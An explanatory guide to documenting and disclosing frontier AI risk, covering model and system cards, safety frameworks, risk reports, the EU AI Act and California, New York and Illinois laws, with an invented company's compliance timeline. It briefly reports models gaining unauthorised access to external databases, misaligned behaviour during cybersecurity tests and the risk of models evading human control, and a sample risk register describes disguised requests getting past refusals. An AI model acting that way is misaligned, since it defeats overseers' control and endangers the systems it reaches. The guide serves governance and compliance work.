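# Documenting and disclosing AI risk management: model cards, risk reports and what is withheld

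## What AI risk documentation is and who reads it

AI risk documentation is the written record of an AI model and of how its developer assessed and managed the model's risks. It includes test plans and results, the reasons for releasing the model or holding it back, the safeguards around it, and whatever went wrong afterwards. Most of this record stays inside the company. Developers publish part of it, mainly as model cards, system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports, and share other parts confidentially with evaluators or governments.

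The stakes are highest with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (each law that regulates them sets its own threshold). These companies know a great deal about their models that nobody else knows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped write for policymakers, gives examples such as the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Companies don't disclose much of this information, sometimes for good reasons such as security.

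### Risk management and its records

Risk management means reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into stages that follow ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. In the planning stage, the organisation decides what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies, analyses, evaluates and mitigates risks.

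For the risk that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, identification means working out who might try this and at which point the model could help them, which practitioners call threat modelling. Analysis means estimating how likely and how bad the harm is, for instance by watching what people can plan with the model's help. Evaluation means comparing that estimate with the criterion from the planning stage to decide whether the risk is acceptable. (AI researchers also call any test of a model an "evaluation", so a "dangerous-capability evaluation" belongs to the analysis stage.) Mitigation means reducing the risk until it meets the criterion, perhaps by blocking certain requests with filters or restricting who gets access.

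Recording and reporting happen at all of these stages. Bengio and colleagues draw the process as a cycle with "risk governance" in the middle, which includes documentation, incident reporting and the allocation of responsibilities. If a team writes down its acceptance criterion only after seeing the test result, the criterion cannot constrain the decision. Companies in many industries therefore keep a risk register, an internal list of identified risks that gives each one's rating, owner, safeguards and their status.

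### Documentation and disclosure, model and system

Disclosure means giving part of the record to someone outside the developer: the public, a customer, an evaluator or an authority. A company can keep excellent records without disclosing any of them, and can publish a polished report even if its records are thin. Options between full publication and silence include redaction and tiered disclosure. Redaction removes specific content before a document goes to a wider readership. Tiered disclosure gives readers different amounts of detail, according to their need and the harm a leak would do.

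A model is also different from a system. The model is the trained network itself, essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The system is what people use. It consists of the model plus its interface, standing instructions, filters, tools, monitoring and access rules. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere.

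Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. A test result for one may therefore not hold for the other. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users would encounter, and noted in each section which one it had used.

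### How the document types developed

The modern documents go back to several proposals from 2018. Machine learning had no standard way of documenting data, so *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed borrowing a practice from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with every component. A dataset's datasheet would record why and how someone collected the data, what it contains and what it is suitable for. One motivating case was a study of three commercial gender classifiers that were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Such problems can start in the data and spread to everything built on it. Gebru and colleagues cautioned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

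A datasheet also doesn't describe how a model trained on the data will behave. To fill that gap, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a companion document, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a structured document of one to two pages that gives one model's intended uses, test results, limitations and basic facts about how it was made. Its main novelty was reporting performance separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues argued that systematic errors had previously been discovered only after models were in use and the people they failed had complained.

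Neither document covers a product that chains several models together. Researchers at IBM had raised this point shortly before model cards appeared, in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), which proposed documenting the finished service. A speech translation service, for example, may combine speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, but the customer sees only the final output. Safe components can add up to an unsafe system, and the reverse is also possible. The people who build such a service are mostly data scientists and the people who buy it are mostly software developers, which the IBM team thought made a standard format more necessary. They based their template on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product based on its own tests. This gives weaker assurance than third-party certification, and they proposed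 it as a voluntary start.

A system card is a longer document than a model card and describes a model as deployed, including its safety tests and safeguards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain from data to product. Meta's 22 cards are written for general users and explain systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use the name for detailed accounts of the tests they ran before a release. Anthropic's September card covers seven areas of testing in more than 200 pages. Google uses "model card" for its Gemini models and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", so a document's title does not reliably indicate its contents.

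Model cards and system cards describe an existing model but do not commit the developer in advance to act on a bad result. Since 2023, several companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches set thresholds. The core of a framework is a conditional promise, such as adding specified security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers committed to publishing such frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The promises differ a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "high" risk rating at Meta meant that the company would not release the model, while at Microsoft it meant further review and mitigation.

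A risk report is a document that argues from evidence how much risk remains from everything the developer is running, which a framework and a system card don't establish even together. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, the company began publishing regular risk reports under a policy it adopted in February 2026. They cover all of its models, whereas a system card covers one new model. The documents refer to each other. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and cited its August risk report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

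Two other terms turn up in this company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, and some safety frameworks call for one. A transparency report, in the sense of California's law SB 53, is the document that a developer must publish with a new frontier model. (Bengio and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any public account of a company's risk management. At least 20 developers have published one under a voluntary scheme of the G7 countries.)

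### The readers and their decisions

People read these documents to make different decisions, as one test finding from Anthropic's September card can illustrate. Anthropic judged that its new model had reached a level it calls CB-1, which means the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

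| Reader | Decision | What this reader needs to know about the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's staff and board | Whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards | How close the model came to CB-2, how sure the testers are, who answers for the safeguards |
| Downstream developers, who build products on another company's model | Whether to build on this model, and on which version | Which legitimate biology requests the safeguards will block, and how to apply for wider access |
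| Users | What to use the model for | That it will refuse some biology questions, and why |
| Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or review risk claims | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | The tasks, the version under test, the scores, and what result would have changed the verdict |
| Authorities | Whether to intervene, ask for more tests or change the rules | The full finding, including details too dangerous to publish |
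| Investors | Whether to put money into the company | Whether the finding could delay products or bring liability, and who on the board is responsible |
| The public | How far to trust the company, and what to ask of politicians | In plain words, what the model could help someone do and what stands in the way |

Evaluators need the most detail. They need to know about elicitation, the effort testers made to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or repeated attempts, because a low score is weak evidence of safety if testers made little effort. They also need to know what result would have crossed the risk threshold, though a board member can perhaps work with the verdict alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the next version of the model, cites a trial in which teams worked on biological research problems with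 the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model, though no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

Authorities may have access to information that other readers do not. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only governments should receive commercially sensitive facts about training runs and deployment. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to rival developers, but rivals would receive it only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that these categories overlap, since a new technique for aligning a model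 is both a safeguard and a trade secret. They also set conditions for governments, including that they be able to keep the material secure and understand it. Where an authority has a legal right to inspect, the developer keeps a technical file, the detailed internal documentation that it must be able to show on demand.

Investors want something else again. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow the accountants' notion of materiality: information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the reader's decision. By that test benchmark scores are useful to researchers and customers and mean little to most investors, who would rather know where the risks concentrate and which executive is responsible for them. Some readers care about the model, others about the system, and others about the corporation. Allison-Hope and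 Wallace conclude that no single report will satisfy everyone. (Wallace works at Partnership on AI, which is drafting disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope consults for it.)

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines published test results for more than 5,800 models into one database and displays the same evidence in two modes, one for researchers and one for policy readers. This seems right for ordinary benchmark scores, where the problem is mostly how to present them. It helps less with a finding like CB-1, because some of the information an evaluator or authority needs should not be public.

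### What documentation is for

Proponents claim that documentation improves decisions inside the company, helps buyers make informed choices and supports accountability. Gebru and colleagues asked dataset creators to read all the documentation questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use model cards to compare models and stop using them in unsuitable settings. They also thought that a person harmed by a model could use its card when seeking a remedy.

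Kolt and colleagues put more weight on outside scrutiny. They argued that careless companies will have a reason to invest more in safety if experts can check developers' safety claims. Their other main purpose for disclosure is to provide evidence for policy. Disclosure gives governments this evidence sooner, which helps with a dilemma Bengio and colleagues describe, in which acting early on little evidence may entrench bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed.

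The documentation also has a commercial purpose. Arnold and colleagues presented FactSheets as a way to earn customers' trust, because they saw a lack of trust as an obstacle to selling AI for high-stakes uses. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) warns that developers may see model cards merely as marketing.

These purposes can call for different document designs, including different uses of automation. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because a team that leaves the work to software skips the reflection that datasheets are meant to prompt. Reuel and colleagues extract as much as they can automatically, arguing that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and that such forms have never caught on widely. Each position is reasonable for its intended reader, the creators in the first case and outsiders who want to compare models in the second.

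## Working out what must be recorded and published

A developer's legal duties depend mainly on how much computing power it used to train a model, its revenue in the previous year, and where it offers the model. The most detailed rules for frontier developers are in the EU's AI Act and in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. These laws measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as adding two numbers. The EU and New York both amended their laws in 2026, so many older guides give outdated dates or thresholds.

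### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification used more than about a third of the original training compute, which is far more than most downstream developers use.

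Article 53 of the Act requires four things:

- **Technical documentation of the model**, covering how the developer trained and tested it. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request it, and so can national authorities.
- **Information for downstream developers**, so that they understand what the model can and can't do and can meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum.
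- **A policy for complying with EU copyright law**, including how the developer respects publishers who have opted out of data mining.
- **A public summary of the training content**, on a template from the AI Office.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to produce the first two documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

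The annexes are fairly terse, and most large developers work instead from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that explains how to comply. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which lists every item to record and who should see it. The main entries divide up as follows.

| Entries in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
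| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, release dates, type of architecture, kinds of input and output, licence, acceptable-use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the training process and reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
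| Training time and compute | Figures | Range or order of magnitude | No |

The form also has entries for energy use, which downstream developers don't receive. A signatory must give downstream developers their part without waiting for a request, and should normally answer their further questions within 14 days. The signatory keeps the authorities' part on file until the AI Office requests it, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. A request must state its purpose and cover only what the authority needs for its task. For example, a national regulator checking a medical product built on the model might need to know how the signatory selected the training data. Signatories keep each version of the form for ten years.

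So downstream developers learn what the model is, how they may use it and roughly where its data came from, but nothing about how much compute went into it. The form also contains little about the model's dangers; the Code covers risk assessments in a different chapter.

The summary of training content is the one EU document that every provider must publish, including open-source providers. The template has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the amount of training data of each type in broad bands. The second lists the sources: public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The third describes how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. For scraped data, the provider names the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies need only name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.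 A large newspaper can therefore probably find out whether a provider scraped its site, but the owner of a small blog probably can't. Nobody can look up a particular article or book. A provider that keeps training the model has to update the summary at least every six months.

### Extra EU duties for the largest models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

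The safety and security chapter of the Code turns this into two main documents. One is a safety framework, which a signatory must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission and then send to the AI Office within five business days. The other is a Model Report, a kind of risk report on the individual model, which the AI Office should normally receive by the day of release. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public sees much less than the AI Office does.

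The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own method is adequate. The Commission has said that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to punish anyone for breaking the model rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

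### What the digital omnibus changed

In 2026, the EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are products in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, but not its duties for general-purpose models. The delay came in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry.

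A company that makes a high-risk system must prepare a technical file, sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act and, for most stand-alone systems, register it in an EU database. The omnibus delays these duties by about 16 months for hiring tools. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so the delay also increases the number of exempt products.

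The package also created two new prohibited practices, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The package gave no extra time to a frontier developer that only supplies a model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Its final version dates from 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

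All three use the same thresholds, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall only on large developers.

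The laws also share a narrow definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply in full without addressing discrimination or privacy. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

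Large developers must produce three kinds of documents in each state. The first is a safety framework, which they must publish, review every year and follow. The New York State Senate's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lists ten topics for the framework, including risk thresholds, security of the model weights and the use of outside assessors. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

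The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must publish a short version with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. Under the New York and Illinois texts, a developer can include all this in a system card or model card instead of writing a separate document.

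The third is confidential. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months, and no transparency report is due until the model is released. New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their freedom-of-information laws.

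Both kinds of frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
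| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed yearly |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

#### False statements and broken promises

The laws set no standard for how safe a model has to be. They leave the thresholds and safeguards to the developer, but a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. This turns a formerly voluntary promise into one that a state attorney general can enforce. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. New York may have tried to limit this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while the Illinois text requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

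Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The ban doesn't mention any particular kind of document, so on a plain reading it is broader than the publication duties and also covers blog posts, interviews and voluntary reports.

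Penalties in the three states are much lower than in the EU. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. New York and Illinois also impose duties on smaller frontier developers, but their civil penalties apply only to large ones.

#### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

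From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to pursue violations. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, and developers share the scheme's running costs. The new office can also write further rules, which could, for instance, require developers to send it their frameworks directly.

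Illinois has a similar registration system, but an audit requirement sets its law apart. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

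The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no notes away. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

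The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, but not with its separate section on incident reporting. A company that followed a weak framework perfectly would pass. Even so, the act is the first US law to require an outsider to compare a frontier developer's public account with its unredacted record.

It isn't clear who will do this work. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors tend to lack AI safety expertise, and safety researchers tend to lack audit experience or the required independence.

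Illinois requires a framework only from 2028, but it sets no such delay for transparency reports, which must summarise assessments the developer made under its framework. This mismatch will rarely matter in practice, because any developer large enough to owe the summaries will usually have published a framework for California already.

### The federal position

No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish a framework or a risk assessment. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review process for new frontier models. Latham & Watkins describes the process as voluntary.

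Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order doesn't repeal any state law. Only Congress or a court could relieve developers of these duties, so for now a developer should plan to comply with all three.

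New York can accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois can treat compliance with a federal scheme as compliance with its whole act, but only if the scheme includes independent audits at least as strict as the act's. A voluntary review before release wouldn't meet that condition.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of a failed attempt at stricter rules. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required, among other things, that developers be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the veto led to an expert working group, whose recommendations shaped the narrower 2025 bill. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called its approach "trust but verify".

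The argument is that companies have most of the expertise and the technology changes too quickly for a legislature to write good technical rules. So the state lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose what they do and the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the claims. Over time, lawmakers should also learn from the disclosures which practices work, and can write firmer rules if they need to.

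*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems largely right. The quarterly summaries and incident reports give the state some new information, but they come from the companies it is supposed to be checking. The Illinois audit partly addresses the problem, but it won't produce evidence until 2028.

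*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, looks at SB 53 a year after it passed. It is mostly a guide to implementing the law and doesn't score companies' compliance. It judges the law favourably overall, calling it "a critical first step", and New York and Illinois have already copied the approach. Singer and colleagues also argue that the need has become more urgent, because risks that were hypothetical have turned into documented incidents in which models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

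They say California still has to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and work out a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also treat some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. A compliance team would most like an answer to the last question, because until the state gives guidance, a developer has to decide for itself how much detail is enough, with other companies' frameworks as the main point of comparison.

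The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which is useful but may also affect their judgment. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California agency that receives the reports. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### Voluntary standards and how much force they have

Developers regularly mention three voluntary instruments in their documents. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Any organisation can use it for free. NIST doesn't certify anyone, and there is no penalty for ignoring the framework.

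ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits. Companies can hire an accredited body to certify them against it, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract. The certificate shows that the company has a working process for managing AI, but not that a particular model is safe. It also doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies with the EU's AI Act.

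The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they apply it through a reporting framework, which is a questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them.

These instruments have some indirect legal weight. The state laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, which a developer that ignores NIST and ISO entirely would struggle to do. If a company exaggerates its handling of catastrophic risk in a voluntary G7 report, the state bans on false statements may well apply.

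### A worked example

Tarnwell is an invented company with its headquarters in San Francisco. On 1 October 2026 it starts training its first large model. It plans to use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. Its revenue was $420 million in 2025 and $620 million in 2026, and it stays above $500 million in 2027. It has signed the whole EU Code of Practice. On 1 March 2027 it will release the model, with closed weights, to customers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. In January 2028 it plans to start selling European employers a tool for screening job applications.

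The total is 9 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 12 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and just above the states' threshold of 10²⁶. During 2026 Tarnwell is a frontier developer under California law but not a large one, because that status depends on the previous year's revenue. It becomes large on 1 January 2027.

Tarnwell knows by 1 October that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so EU rules require it to notify the Commission by 15 October. Under the Code, it then has four weeks, until 12 November, to finish its safety framework, and five business days after finishing to send it in. Because Tarnwell is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there before the release.

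| Date | Document | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 15 October 2026 | Notice that the model will pass the EU threshold | European Commission |
| By 19 November 2026 | Safety framework under the Code | AI Office |
| 1 January 2027 | Safety framework under SB 53 | Public |
| Every three months from January 2027 | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | California; New York and Illinois too once their laws cover the model |
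| Before 1 March 2027 | Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois agencies |
| By 1 March 2027 | Safety framework under the RAISE Act | Public |
| By 1 March 2027 | Transparency report, as part of the system card | Public |
| By 1 March 2027 | EU summary of training content; California training-data documentation | Public |
| By 1 March 2027 | Model Report | AI Office |
| By 1 March 2027 | Model Documentation Form and copyright policy | Downstream developers get their part of the form; authorities get theirs on request |
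| From 1 January 2028 | Framework under SB 315, and the first yearly audit | Public and Illinois authorities |
| January 2028 | Technical file, declaration of conformity and database entry for the hiring tool | Authorities; part of the database entry is public |

Several of these can be the same document. One framework could satisfy all three states if Tarnwell writes it to New York's more demanding wording, and one system card can serve as the transparency report everywhere. Illinois requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in machine-readable form, so Tarnwell should prepare them that way. A separate California law, mentioned in the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), requires the training data documentation and covers generative AI systems of any size. That documentation overlaps with the EU summary, but the EU's template is compulsory, so Tarnwell can't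 simply reuse the California text.

The audit date follows from the general start date of 1 January 2028, because that is later than 1 April 2027, ninety days after Tarnwell became large. If the auditor delivers its report on 30 September 2028, Tarnwell must publish the summary and the redacted report by 30 October.

Small changes in the facts would shorten the list or delay parts of it. If Tarnwell skipped the reinforcement learning, its training would stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it would have no duties under the three states' frontier laws, while its EU duties would stay the same. If it kept the reinforcement learning but earned only $480 million in 2026, the state laws would require only a short transparency report, incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk during 2027. Its 2027 revenue would make it a large developer on 1 January 2028, when it would start to need the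 frameworks and registrations. The Illinois audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 31 March. The EU would still require every document in its part of the table, because the AI Act's duties for model providers have no revenue threshold.

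## Keeping the internal risk record

Tarnwell, the invented company from the previous section, has until 1 March 2027 to state how it trained its model, which tests it ran and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If its staff kept good notes during the work, they can mostly select what they need from those notes. Otherwise they will have to reconstruct the information from old code, chat messages and memory.

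Teams won't be able to recover some information later if they don't record it. They can measure a model's accuracy again next year, but they have to write down the reasons for their decisions at the time. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), which reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies of documentation, points out that nobody can tell from examining a finished system how people labelled its data or which legal and ethical reviews took place.

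### What the record holds

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a technical file must contain for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. A developer that supplies only a general-purpose model doesn't have to follow it, but it is a good starting checklist for a frontier developer because it covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The right-hand column below adds what a frontier developer would also need in practice.

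| Part of the record | Required by Annex IV | Worth adding for a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System description and versions | Intended purpose, current version and its relation to earlier ones, hardware, links to other software | Which weights, standing instructions, filters and tools made up the system on each date |
| Data provenance | Where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it | What the team removed as dangerous, and any test questions that leaked into the training data |
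| Risk register | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, a detailed description of the risk management system | A separate entry for each risk, including deliberate misuse |
| Test plans and raw results | Procedures, metrics, test data, logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Pass marks from before the test, elicitation methods, full transcripts |
| Safeguards and their tests | Human oversight and cybersecurity measures | How often each safeguard failed under attack |
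| Decisions and sign-offs | Key design choices and trade-offs, with the rationale and assumptions | Who approved the release, on what evidence, and who objected |
| Monitoring plan | How the provider will evaluate performance after sale | Which events reopen a risk entry |

The file also describes the changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime. If the provider has already planned some changes, it can describe and test them in the original file, which suits a product that gets frequent updates.

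Version records matter because a new filter can change what a system does even if the weights stay the same. Dates and signatures on test reports let a later reader check whether the team chose its pass mark before seeing the score. For the same reason, staff should add new ratings to the register without deleting the old ones.

Recording dissent is worthwhile even though Annex IV doesn't require providers to do it, because a later reader can then see which doubts the decision-maker knew about. A useful note briefly states the objection, the evidence for it, the reply, and what result would settle the matter. However, a written objection could turn up in a lawsuit, so some companies will prefer to keep such arguments oral.

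Misuse is a common gap in the register. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. What people can do with a frontier model depends on prompts, tools and the surrounding software, so a list of intended uses gives little idea of the unintended ones.

### A risk register entry

Suppose Tarnwell's model can write and run code on its own. One risk is that it helps an unskilled attacker break into a computer network. The company's entry for this risk shortly before release might look like this (all numbers are invented).

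| Field | Entry on 22 February 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | Someone without specialist skills uses the model to disable the network of a hospital or utility |
| System | Release candidate 3, filter version 12, code-running tool on |
| Pathway to harm | The attacker opens an account, disguises the request to get past the model's refusals, has the model find and exploit weaknesses in the network, and shuts down services that people depend on |
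| Rating before safeguards | 0.5 successful attacks a year |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring |
| Rating after safeguards | 0.025 successful attacks a year; the limit is 0.05 |
| Evidence | 8 February: with refusals removed, the model broke into a simulated network in 1 of 40 runs. 15 February: 6 of 120 disguised requests got past the safeguards |
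| Assumptions | 200 serious attempts a year; real networks are ten times harder to break into than the simulated one |
| Owner | Head of cyber safety |
| Objection | A tester considers 40 runs too few and wants 200 before release |
| Decision | The chief executive accepts the risk, because the larger test would delay the release by five weeks |
| Triggers for review | New model version; better agent software; success in more than 5% of simulated runs; a confirmed attack; otherwise 22 August 2027 |
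| Statements that depend on this entry | System card, EU Model Report, customer guide |

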